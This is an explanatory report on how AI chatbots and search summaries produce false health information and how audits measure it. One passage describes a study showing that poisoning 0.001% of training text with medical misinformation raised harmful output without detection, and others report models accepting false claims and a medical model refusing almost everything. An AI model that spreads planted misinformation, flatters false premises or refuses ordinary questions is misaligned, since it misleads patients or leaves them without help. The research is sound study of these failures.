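# AI factual errors in public health communication and their effect on behaviour

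## How people use AI for health questions, and the terms needed to study the answers

Factual errors in public health communication are statements about disease, vaccines or risk that contradict the best available evidence, or that mislead by omission or by false balance (presenting a settled question as an open dispute between two comparable sides). Doctors, newspapers and health agencies made such errors long before AI systems existed. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, hundreds of millions of people have begun to ask AI systems health questions. These systems write a new answer each time, and some of the answers are wrong. Researchers want to know how often that happens and whether a wrong answer changes what people do, which is harder to find out.

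### From a question to an action

A parent whose one-year-old is due for a first measles vaccination might ask an AI whether the vaccine is riskier than measles. The correct answer is that the vaccine is much safer. Measles can cause pneumonia, brain inflammation and death, while the vaccine's usual side effects are a sore arm, a fever or a mild rash.

If the parent asks ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot, a large language model (LLM) writes the answer. An LLM is a program trained on large amounts of text that works by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. On Google, the parent may instead see an AI search summary, a machine-written answer that appears above the links even if the parent didn't ask for AI. Both kinds of system often use retrieval, in which the software first fetches documents, such as a government page on measles, and gives them to the model to base its answer on.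 The answer can still be wrong, because the fetched page may contain errors or the model may misstate a correct page.

The answer must then pass through three more steps to affect the child's health. It may change the parent's belief about how dangerous the vaccine is. A changed belief may change the parent's intention, which is what they say they will do about the vaccine. A changed intention may change uptake, which is whether the child gets the dose. Intention and uptake can easily differ. A parent who intends to vaccinate can miss the appointment, and one who has decided against it can give way when a nursery asks for the vaccination record. So nobody can calculate the number of missed doses from an error rate, and a study that measures only intention cannot show whether uptake changed.

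Parents also differ in their existing views on vaccines. Vaccine hesitancy means delaying, refusing or doubting vaccination when vaccines are available, and it includes many people who are far from firmly refusing. Drew Altman, the head of the health-policy research organisation KFF, concluded from its polling that only a very small share of the American public holds definitive anti-vaccine views. A single answer could plausibly sway an unsure parent for or against vaccination.

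Accurate health advice can also fail to lead to the right action. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), a test of how well LLMs tell patients what to do next, includes ChatGPT's May 2026 reply to a user who felt dizzy and asked what to do. The reply began with advice to sit down and sip water, then gave a long list of symptoms that call for an ambulance, followed by some common causes. It didn't ask whether the user felt faint and could walk steadily until its last sentence. The medical content was relevant, but the researchers judged that the right next step was to ask those questions, with a few brief precautions, and a dizzy person may not read to the end.

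### Errors, repeated falsehoods and disinformation

If the AI gives the parent a wrong answer, it might cite a clinical trial that never took place, with a made-up count of deaths among vaccinated infants. A fact, study or reference that a model invents is called a fabrication, or more commonly a hallucination. Or the AI might say that the measles vaccine causes autism, repeating a falsehood that people were spreading more than twenty years before ChatGPT appeared. Both errors mislead the parent equally, but the remedies differ. Better source documents should help against repeated falsehoods, but they do much less against a model that misreports good sources or makes up new ones.

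The two can become hard to tell apart over time, because an invention that gets into print becomes material for later answers. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* reports that a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026 identified over 4,000 invented references among almost 2.5 million biomedical papers from 2023 onwards.

Disinformation is a falsehood that someone spreads knowing it to be false. Someone who has a chatbot write fifty fake articles about vaccine deaths is producing disinformation, and the chatbot may be working exactly as that person wishes. An error is a false answer that was supposed to be true. Disinformation can cause errors when someone plants false pages where a search tool will retrieve them. The planted pages are disinformation, but the false answer a parent then reads is an error, because nobody at the search company meant it to be false.

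### How many people ask

The best evidence of growth in the United States comes from KFF, which has twice asked adults how often they use AI tools or chatbots to find health information and advice. In June 2024, 17% did so at least once a month. By May 2026 the share was 29%, as KFF (2026) reported. In the full results published alongside that report, KFF (2026) shows that weekly use (including daily use) rose from 13% to 20%, while the share who never use AI for health fell from 63% to 41%. Daily use rose only from 6% to 7%. The largest rise, from 19% to 31%, was in people who use AI for health "occasionally", which is probably how a question about one vaccination would come up. *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, reports the biggest increases among first-time users and adults aged 45 and older.

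Other surveys report different figures. *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 5,111 adults in October 2025. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults at the end of 2025. KFF (2026) asked a different question in its poll in late February and early March 2026. The most recent survey, reported in Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, covered 3,488 adults in June 2026.

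| Survey | When | What counted as use | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues (Pew) | October 2025 | Gets health information from chatbots at least sometimes | 22% |
| Raynes and Maese (Gallup) | October–December 2025 | Used an AI tool or chatbot for health in the past 30 days | 25% |
| KFF | February–March 2026 | Sought physical or mental health advice from AI in the past year | 32% |
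| KFF | May 2026 | Uses AI tools for health at least monthly | 29% |
| KFF | May 2026 | Uses AI tools for health at least occasionally | about 60% |
| Pew Research Center | June 2026 | Ever uses chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |

The period asked about explains less of the spread than one might expect. KFF's figure for the past year (32%) is barely above its figure for monthly use (29%). Yet about ten weeks later, roughly twice the past-year share told KFF that they use AI for health at least occasionally. Use could not plausibly have grown that much in ten weeks, so the wording probably explains the difference. "Occasionally" has no time limit, so someone who once asked a chatbot about a headache could say yes, whereas the earlier poll asked whether people had sought advice within a definite period.

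The two Pew surveys, which found 22% in October and 34% eight months later in June, also asked questions that differ too much to show a trend in either direction. The 22% leaves out the 18% who answered "rarely" in October. With them included, about 40% used chatbots for health at least rarely, which is more than the 34% who said in June that they ever did so for one of the listed reasons.

Pew's question gave ChatGPT and Gemini as examples, so a respondent who reads Google's AI search summaries every day could honestly answer "never". Gallup's count includes at least some of these readers, but only those who realised they were reading AI text. Raynes and Maese report that 61% of Gallup's recent users named conversational systems such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and 55% named AI tools built into web search. In KFF's poll of early 2026, 68% of adults had looked for health information through a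 search engine in the past year, more than twice the share who had turned to a chatbot. Nobody knows how many of them read an AI summary at the top of the page, but the number of people exposed to AI health answers is surely well above the number who say they use AI for health.

### What they ask

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reports much larger figures because it counts users worldwide. Its *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), published in January, reported that one in four of more than 800 million regular users sent a prompt about healthcare each week, and that more than 40 million people did so every day. In June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) gave the weekly number as more than 230 million. A month later it was over 300 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. OpenAI decides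 what counts as a health question, and its broad definition includes questions about navigating insurance and building healthier habits, so a good part of those 300 million people never ask a question that could be answered with a false medical claim.

*How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft researchers in *Nature Health*, analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot from January 2026. About 22% of the conversations came from the United States. To protect privacy, no researcher read the original conversations. Software removed identifying details, an LLM wrote a short summary of each conversation, and a classifier sorted the conversations by purpose into twelve categories. Clinical scientists labelled a sample by hand to check the sorting.

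General health information made up just over 40% of the conversations. The most common topic within it, at 18.8%, was how particular treatments, medicines or procedures work. Nearly one in five conversations was about a particular person's symptoms, test results or condition. In one in seven of these, that person was someone other than the user, such as a child, parent or partner. Questions about symptoms and emotional health rose in the evening and at night, when clinics are closed. OpenAI estimates that ChatGPT received over 40 million messages a week from the United States about another person's healthcare in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities*.

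The parent's measles question would almost certainly have been classified as general, since it mentions no child and no symptom. Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their classifier put ambiguous questions under general information, so the personal share is a lower bound, and many of the "general" questions may have been asked to help make a decision. The study does not name vaccines among the leading topics in any category it lists, which suggests that they are a small part of the total, though a small part of several hundred million people a week is still many people. The logs also come from one company's product in one month, January, when New Year's resolutions may increase questions about diet and fitness. Because the logs end with the conversation, the researchers could not see what users thought of the answers or whether anyone went to a doctor.

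### Who asks, and why

In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 44% of adults under 30 used chatbots for health, against 17% of those aged 65 and over. Parents of young children are mostly in the younger half of the population, which uses them more. Use also varied by ethnicity, from 56% of Asian Americans (English speakers only) to 39% of Hispanic adults, 35% of Black adults and 29% of White adults. Attitude to AI mattered as much as these differences. Of people who were more excited than concerned about AI, 60% used it for health, compared with 21% of those who were more concerned.

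The surveys disagree on income. Pew found that 48% of upper-income adults and 28% of lower-income adults use AI for health questions, while KFF found that about three in ten adults do so monthly, across income and education groups. The difference may come from the questions asked. Both results could be right if better-off people are more likely to have tried a chatbot for health but poorer users return to it more regularly.

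People mostly turn to AI because it is fast. Among those who had used it for health in the past year, 65% told KFF that a major reason was wanting quick information or support. Other major reasons were looking something up before deciding whether to see a provider (41%) and the comfort of asking in private (36%). Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70-hour weeks, described the first two reasons in *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026). She asks ChatGPT or Copilot whether an ailment is worth taking time off for.

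The surveys measure two different things as cost, the appeal of a free service and a lack of access to care, and the second is much rarer. In Pew's survey, 22% of all adults, or roughly two-thirds of those who use chatbots for health, gave getting information at little or no cost as a reason. Among KFF's users, 19% said that a major reason was that they could not afford a provider, and 18% that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Gallup's recent users gave similar answers, with 14% unable to pay for a visit and 16% unable to reach a provider. These access problems were more common among poorer and younger users. In households earning under $24,000 a year, 32% of Gallup's recent users had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. In KFF's poll, 38% of users under 30 cited the lack of a provider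 or an appointment, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. People who cannot see a doctor may have no visit at which a wrong answer would be caught.

### How far users say they trust the answers

Polls also disagree about how much users trust AI health information. KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information. In Gallup's poll, Raynes and Maese put trust among recent users at 33%. Most of the gap arises because Gallup offered a middle option, which a third of its respondents chose, and KFF did not. The shares who distrust the information are almost the same, at 31% in KFF's poll and 34% in Gallup's. So about a third of users distrust the information but use it anyway, and the rest range from neutral to trusting. Few users rate the information highly. In Gallup's poll, 4% of users trusted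 it strongly, and in Pew's October 2025 survey, 18% of chatbot users rated it extremely or very accurate, according to Healthcare Dive.

People who do not use AI for health trust it much less than those who do. In KFF's poll, only 18% of non-users trusted it. Using AI may build trust, or people who already trust it may be more likely to start using it. A single poll cannot distinguish between these explanations.

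Confidence has grown along with use. In 2024, 42% of adults were at least somewhat confident that they could tell true from false in what a chatbot wrote. In May 2026, KFF asked a slightly narrower question, about AI health information, and 56% of adults said they could tell true from false, including 69% of monthly users. Neither survey tested whether respondents could identify a false answer. Among Gallup's recent users, 11% said that AI had given them health advice they believed was unsafe. This figure leaves out unsafe advice that users thought was sound.

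## How false statements get into AI health answers

False statements can enter an AI health answer at every stage, from model training to retrieval to writing the answer. Fixing one kind of error can also make another more common.

### False claims in the training text

In 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper suggesting a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. The journal retracted it in 2010, but by then articles, forum posts and web pages had been repeating the claim for twelve years. Much of that text is still online, where developers can collect it to train models. Training a model to predict the next piece of text does not mark which sentences have been retracted. A BMJ blog post describes a test in which researchers gave ChatGPT 217 retracted or otherwise problematic papers to analyse. It never mentioned a retraction, and it praised some of the papers as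 "world-leading".

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in The Pile, a popular public collection of training text, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to make harmful medical errors, even though only one in every 100,000 tokens had been replaced. When the false text was about vaccines, harmful content rose by 4.8%, according to a passage of the paper quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. TechSpot reports that models trained on versions with more false text also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the false text had not covered.

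A rise of 4.8% is modest. The bigger problem is that developers would not have detected the corruption with the tests they routinely use for medical LLMs, because the corrupted models scored as well as clean ones. Developers do not always disclose their training data, according to a journal editorial reposted in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, so it is hard to know how much false medical text commercial models learn from. The training text includes thousands of rebuttals of a famous falsehood such as the autism claim, but it may include none of an obscure claim about a rare side effect, which is probably more likely to survive as a result.

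Developers can filter the training text, but nobody can check trillions of words by hand. Alber and colleagues instead screened the finished answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful content, but about one warning in five was a false alarm, as implied by its F1 score of 85.7%, which combines missed errors and false alarms. The screen also depends on the relevant relationship being in the database, which is less likely for a new vaccine or outbreak.

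### Invented facts and references

A model can write fluently about a subject it has learned little about. If a parent asks for a trial of the measles vaccine in infants, the model has been trained on so many references that it can produce plausible authors, a journal, a year and page numbers whether or not such a trial exists. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* that ChatGPT sometimes merged the titles of two similar studies and got some identification numbers wrong by a single digit. It seemed to cite well-established studies with distinctive titles correctly more often than studies whose titles closely resembled others. The researchers didn't test the mechanism, but one would expect this pattern if the model were rebuilding references from fragments.

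In February and March 2026, Bernstein and colleagues asked ChatGPT for references on 70 orthopaedic recommendations. Web search was available but ran only when ChatGPT triggered it. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) switched search off during the same period and asked three models for exactly ten recent papers on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of brain injuries and strokes. *Trust, truth and transparency* (Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy, 2026) reports an August 2025 test that put patients' questions about common operations to nine chatbots.

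| Test | System | Web search | References that did not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidhu and colleagues, August 2025 | Grok 3 | Ordinary settings | 34% |
| Sidhu and colleagues, August 2025 | ChatGPT-5 | Ordinary settings | 2% |
| Sidhu and colleagues, August 2025 | Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three others | Ordinary settings | 0% |
| Bernstein and colleagues, February–March 2026 | ChatGPT-5 | Available | 7% |
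| Seifi and Seyfi, March 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 | Off | 8% |
| Seifi and Seyfi, March 2026 | GPT-5.3 | Off | 27% |
| Seifi and Seyfi, March 2026 | Grok-4 | Off | 50% |

Grok 4 invented none of its references in one test and half of them in another. Search probably accounts for much of that gap, but the tasks also differed. Web pages about appendicitis are easy to find, whereas a model working from memory would struggle to list ten recent papers on a narrow specialty. Seifi and Seyfi told the models not to make anything up but also required ten references every time, so a model that had learned only six could not follow both instructions. The results varied widely by topic. Grok 4 invented none of its references on dangerous pressure inside the skull, but nine out of ten on brain monitoring.

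The definitions also differ. Bernstein and colleagues counted a study as invented if PubMed, the main index of medical papers, didn't list it, so their count may include some real ones. Sidhu and colleagues counted irrelevant references along with non-existent ones.

Chatbots in everyday use seem to invent fewer references than they once did. Bernstein and colleagues cite tests of early ChatGPT versions in which between 18% and 39.6% of references did not exist, and a later test of ChatGPT-4o mini that found 7.9%. Their own figure is 7.13%, but they warn that the questions and settings differed too much for this to count as a further improvement. There is less sign of progress when models write from memory, and GPT-5.3's rate of 27% is in the middle of the earlier range. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found a similar pattern when it measured how often models name software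 packages that do not exist. The best of five recent models did so in 3.63% of its mentions, against 3.59% for the best model of 2024, although the weaker models had caught up.

Search has not eliminated the problem either. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, every general chatbot tested returned some invented citations. OpenEvidence, a specialist medical tool, did not. It may look papers up in existing collections instead of having the model write the citation.

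These figures don't measure how often medical statements are false, because an invented reference can accompany sound advice. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 scored above senior trainees on a postgraduate orthopaedic exam, but a third of its references were invented or misrepresented, whether its answers were right or wrong. Invented medical content is harder to count. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written medical text and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. At that rate, if such errors fell at random, a text of twenty sentences would have about a one in four chance of containing at least one.

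Models also invent missing details when they are given a document to read. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested four models on reading Indian outpatient prescriptions, and GPT-5.6 made up nearly three entries per run on average. Across the four models, most of the invented entries about medicines were generic drug names, which the prescriptions never show and a model has to supply from its training. Models make up references in the same way, but an invented drug name could put the wrong drug in a patient's record.

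A system can also produce fewer false statements by declining to answer some questions. Bernstein and colleagues describe a study in which a system that based its answers on a curated medical database hallucinated far less but left more questions unanswered. A parent might be better off with no answer than with a made-up trial, but a company may lose users if its chatbot declines more often than its competitors' chatbots do.

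### Weak and commercial sources

When an AI system searches before answering, its answer depends on the pages it finds, and some of their owners have something to sell. Parents of autistic children, for instance, can find many clinics offering stem cell treatment. Jeremy Snyder of Simon Fraser University in Canada says that confirming a benefit for autism, cerebral palsy or Alzheimer's disease would take much more research. He and his colleagues asked six chatbots questions such as whether stem cells are good for autism, using locations in five cities in North America and Europe.

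Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports results, published in November, in which 540 queries produced 5,025 links. Of these, 23.4% led to for-profit businesses selling treatments and only 3.7% to governments and other public institutions. About half led to research institutions, and most of the rest to news media and community organisations.

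The share of links that went to for-profit providers was 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok. Since the questions were the same, most of this difference presumably comes from how each system searches for and selects sources, so developers could reduce it.

Of the for-profit links, 17.3% led to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that does not involve stem cells and that nobody had asked the chatbots about. The researchers believe these clinics published pages on stem cells purely to appear in related searches. If such pages rank well, chatbots that draw on search results are more likely to use them.

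The researchers counted where the links led, so the 23.4% measures how much the answers rely on commercial sources. The share of false answers could be much lower, because a chatbot can link to a clinic while telling the reader that the clinic's treatment is unproven. Snyder objects that the chatbots present information as settled fact beside a small link that looks reputable, and few readers will check who owns the page.

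A chatbot can avoid inventing references and still rely on poor sources. Sidhu and colleagues tested nine chatbots on surgical questions, and three clinicians rated the quality of each reference from 1 to 5. ChatGPT-5 invented very few references, but its average rating of 2.39 was the lowest of the nine. More than half of its references were health portals, news sites or blogs, and it cited Wikipedia 11 times in six answers. DeepSeek's DeepThink mode invented a quarter of its references, but its real ones averaged 4.37. ChatGPT-5 Think, a version that spends longer reasoning before it answers, did well on both measures, inventing no references and averaging about 4.5.

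Limiting searches to guidelines, journals and public health bodies keeps out the clinics' websites, but leaves fewer sources on questions that official pages have not yet covered, such as a rumour that began last week. Better sources also help only if the answer reflects them. The BMJ post cites a study of 58,800 medical queries in which between 50% and 90% of answers were unsupported or contradicted by the sources the models gave.

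### False claims in clinical language

The Simon Fraser University researchers note that clinics selling unproven stem cell treatments "use the language of scientific research". That style may itself help a false claim get into an AI answer. Mahmud Omar and colleagues, many of them at the Mount Sinai health system in New York, tested this in a study that *The Lancet Digital Health* published in early 2026. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that they gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts, but Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* mentions only nine models and over a million prompts.

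The prompts drew on three kinds of text. The researchers took real hospital discharge notes and had doctors insert one false recommendation into each. One such recommendation was that patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms. The researchers also collected common health myths from Reddit and wrote 300 short clinical scenarios, which doctors checked. They asked the models whether each text contained false medical information, and counted a claim as accepted if a model did not flag it as false.

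Omar told Live Science, in *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'*, that the models accepted about a third of the false claims overall. They accepted 46.1% of the false recommendations in discharge notes but only 8.9% of the Reddit myths. Omar thinks this is because models have learned to treat clinical language as a sign of authority and judge a claim by whether it sounds like something a trustworthy source would say.

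That comparison alone cannot prove the point, because the notes and the Reddit posts contained different claims. A myth that circulates on Reddit has probably attracted many rebuttals, which the models may have learned, whereas nobody had written a rebuttal of the cold milk advice in that note. The note also surrounded its one false line with accurate ones. In a better test, the researchers kept the claim the same and changed only its presentation. Acceptance rose when they added that a senior clinician with long experience confirmed the claim, and fell by almost 20 percentage points on average when they added that many people supported it. So presentation affects acceptance, even if it explains only part of the gap between 46% and 9%.

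Models adapted for medicine did consistently worse than general ones despite their extra training, according to the editorial reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Larger models generally did better. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) accepted over 45% of false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion mostly stayed below 25%. GPT-4o accepted 10.6%, the lowest rate apart from that of MediPhi, a medical model that accepted none only because it refused to answer almost everything.

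GPT-4o dates from 2024, so today's leading models may well do better, and Omar suggests rerunning the test on each new generation to find out. The test matters most for people who paste a hospital letter into a chatbot and ask what it means, because the chatbot could repeat an error in the letter as confirmed advice. Fake research can get into answers in much the same way, as happened with an invented disease called bixonimania. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes earlier work in which Omar's group found that one misleading phrase in a prompt can lead to a confident wrong answer, a problem closely related to false premises and sycophancy.

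### Lost qualifiers

A model can mislead readers when it shortens a correct page. The MMR vaccine is safe for nearly everyone, but it contains weakened live viruses, so doctors do not give it during pregnancy or to people with severely weakened immune systems. If a summary includes only the statement that the vaccine is safe, it omits the warning that matters most to a pregnant reader.

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 types of medical error, several of which involve lost or altered qualifiers. In its example of overgeneralisation, a treatment that can help people with severe, treatment-resistant depression is described as an effective treatment for depression. An answer may explain that people often feel worse in their first two weeks on the antidepressant sertraline, but omit the warning not to stop it suddenly. Or it may recommend the acne drug isotretinoin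 to someone who is pregnant, although the drug can cause severe birth defects. An otherwise correct answer may also give a slightly wrong dose or blood pressure target.

These errors are easy to miss because the rest of the answer can look correct. Developers usually grade medical answers with a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should include or avoid. Farrow and colleagues took AI answers to questions from three medical test sets, had another model insert a single error into each, and scored both versions with the same rubric. The scores often didn't change, and in one case a hundredfold error in a dose made no visible difference. Twelve clinical reviewers examined a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the treatment.

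Rubrics worked best when they told the grader to check a specific fact. In a separate experiment with 490 pairs of correct and false answers, the researchers removed the criteria that checked facts. Among the hardest pairs, the share in which the two answers tied rose from 3.6% to 39%. But rubric writers cannot anticipate every warning that an answer might leave out. Some developers also use rubric scores as a reward during training, and a model trained this way isn't penalized for an omission that the rubric doesn't cover.

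Graders were better at catching a known error when they had a criterion for it or checked answers against retrieved documents. Both methods also led them to flag original answers, though some of these may already have contained errors. Because the researchers planted the errors, the results show how often grading fails but not how often chatbots drop a qualifier in ordinary use. Public health agencies would probably be safest putting the exception in the same sentence as the advice, so that a summary is less likely to separate them.

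### Guidance that changes after training

An answer can also be wrong because it is out of date. In 2023 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised adults aged 60 and over to decide with their doctor whether to have the new vaccine against RSV, a virus that can cause serious lung infections. In 2024 it recommended the vaccine for everyone aged 75 and over, but for people aged 60 to 74 only if they were at higher risk. In 2025 it extended the recommendation to people in their fifties at higher risk. A model whose training text ended in early 2024 would give a healthy 65-year-old the old advice, as fluently as it gives current advice. Even a model trained later will have learned from many pages that state the earlier rule.

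Retrieval is the natural remedy, since a search can find this month's page. It works only if the system searches, and Bernstein and colleagues could not tell when ChatGPT had done so. Users may not be able to either. In Sidhu and colleagues' test, all nine chatbots gave references when the question asked for them, but four gave none otherwise. Asking for sources therefore gives readers a chance to see how old the advice is.

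A search may also return an old page that is still online, or a news story about a rule that has since changed. Publishers have begun to offer help, and BMJ Future Health's *How the BMJ Group is helping AI companies stay up to date* describes one such effort. But current official advice can also be wrong, and a system that always prioritises the latest version will repeat its errors.

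## What audits of chatbots and AI search summaries have found

An audit puts a fixed set of questions to AI systems and grades the answers against stated criteria. Across audits of health answers, researchers judged between zero and about half of the answers wrong or misleading. That variation probably comes more from which questions they asked and what they counted as an error than from differences between chatbots.

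### How an audit works

Audits differ in where their questions come from. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) took its questions about pregnancy and baby care from a public collection of 10.4 million Bing searches. Other auditors write questions around known myths, or word them to provoke a mistake. These stress tests find weaknesses quickly, but their error rates will usually be higher than the rate ordinary users encounter.

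The form of the question also matters. An auditor can quickly mark the answer to "Does the MMR vaccine cause autism?" right or wrong, but a request for the best ways to protect a baby from measles produces a list, and any item on it may be wrong.

Auditors also have to record which model they tested, because one chatbot's name can cover many models. *Comparing five generative AI chatbots' answers to LLM-generated clinical questions* follows CHART, a reporting checklist for studies of this kind, and lists the version of every chatbot except Copilot, which didn't show which model it was using.

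Graders usually work from a rubric. Ideally, at least two experts grade each answer separately, because doctors often disagree about what a good answer contains. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 grades that doctors gave to health answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.681 among doctors and 0.707 between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the doctors. This supports letting a model do the grading, which makes audits of thousands of answers affordable. Because graders disagree, a gap of a few points between two chatbots may reflect the graders rather than the quality of the answers.

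A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so careful auditors ask it more than once to tell persistent errors from rare ones.

### A stress test of five chatbots

BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* describes an audit that Tiller and colleagues published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. In February 2025, they put 50 questions to each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek). Ten questions covered each of five subjects where misinformation is common: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Some questions were closed, often with one correct answer, and others were open, typically asking for a list. The researchers collected one answer per question from each chatbot, 250 in all.

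Two experts in each subject rated the answers as not problematic, somewhat problematic or highly problematic. An answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay reader who followed it without professional guidance to an ineffective treatment or to harm. The experts scored accuracy and completeness, and paid particular attention to false balance. An answer could therefore be rated problematic without containing a false sentence, for instance if it listed an unproven remedy beside a proven one as if the two were comparable.

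The experts rated 49.6% of the answers problematic, including 49 answers (19.6% of the total) that they rated highly problematic. Answers to open questions were much worse than answers to closed ones, and made up 40 of those 49.

The 95% margin of error for a share close to one half, such as this 49.6%, is about 1.96 × √(0.25 / n), where n is the number of independent observations. If all 250 answers were independent, the margin would be about 6 percentage points either way. But the five chatbots answered the same 50 questions, and when one gets a question wrong, the others often do too. If all five always succeeded or failed together, n would be 50 and the margin would be about 14 points. The rate for questions of this sort could then be anywhere from roughly 36% to 63%.

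Each chatbot gave only 50 answers, so it is unwise to rank them. ScienceAlert reports that 58% of Grok's answers were problematic, compared with 52% of ChatGPT's and 50% of Meta AI's. The researchers found no significant difference in overall quality between the five chatbots, although Grok gave more answers rated highly problematic than would be expected by chance, and Gemini gave the fewest.

Answer quality varied more clearly by subject. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gives a score for each subject, with negative scores indicating better answers. Vaccines scored −2.57 and cancer −2.12, compared with +1.25 for stem cells, +3.74 for athletic performance and +4.35 for nutrition. The overall figure of 50% poor answers is therefore too high for vaccines. One plausible reason for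 the differences is that models have learned from many rebuttals of vaccine myths, whereas much writing about diet and sport is contradictory or promotes a product.

The chatbots' references had a median completeness of 40%, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list. The wording of the 250 answers would have given readers little warning, because it was confident and had few caveats. Meta AI declined two questions, on anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments, and the other chatbots declined none. Newer models still produce poor references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that between 18.2% and 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references on rosacea, a skin condition, were fabricated.

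Tiller and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the problem, because they designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice. The answers were also fourteen months old when the study came out, and the companies have since replaced the models, which limits how far the headline result applies today.

Audits with other questions have found lower rates. The rosacea paper cites Draelos and colleagues, who tested four chatbots from the GPT-4o generation on questions from patients seeking medical advice. Between 21.6% (Claude) and 43.2% (Llama) of the answers were problematic, and between 5% and 13% were unsafe. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reports a test of more recent models on a wrist injury, in which 8 of 44 answers contained something inaccurate or misleading. Copilot and Gemini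 3.5 Flash each gave four such answers out of eleven, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. The researchers judged none of the advice potentially harmful. Eleven answers per chatbot are too few to show that one is better than another, and there is far less misinformation about wrist injuries than about stem cells.

### Answers about vaccines

*Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots' Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* found no fabricated information and no wrong figures in four chatbots' answers about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical and other cancers. Laily, Schwab-Reese and colleagues questioned ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and the paid health service Docus in February 2025, the same month as Tiller and colleagues.

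The researchers posed as a 22-year-old man or woman and held two conversations with each chatbot, asking 21 to 24 questions in each. They took some questions from popular Google searches and adapted others from a questionnaire that measures belief in vaccine conspiracies, such as the idea that drug companies hide the dangers. Two researchers coded each answer. Every chatbot stayed neutral or favoured vaccination, but the researchers found broken or irrelevant links, medical jargon and difficult prose. Depending on the chatbot, the average answer needed between ten and thirteen years of schooling to read, above the researchers' limit of eight for a general audience.

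If an audit finds no errors in n independent answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Eight conversations gave at least 168 answers, so the upper limit is just under 2% if all the answers are independent. If only the two dozen or so different questions count as independent, the limit is closer to 13%.

Even so, Laily and colleagues' results differ greatly from those of Tiller and colleagues, and the date can't explain the difference. Laily and colleagues checked whether factual claims and figures agreed with the evidence, whereas Tiller's raters also marked answers down for incompleteness and false balance. Laily and colleagues also asked about one well-documented vaccine and did not ask for lists of treatments.

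The largest test of vaccine knowledge is a benchmark, a standard set of 1,886 multiple-choice questions on 14 vaccines, with 1,340 in English, 296 in Chinese and 250 in Spanish. Chen, Wass and colleagues (2026) assembled it for *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge*. They checked the correct answers against official guidance and published research, then tested 13 models, seven in October 2024 and six in July 2025. Average accuracy was 86.0% in English, 83.7% in Spanish and 80.0% in Chinese. GPT-4o did best overall, at 90.3%, and GPT-3.5 worst, at 77.9%.

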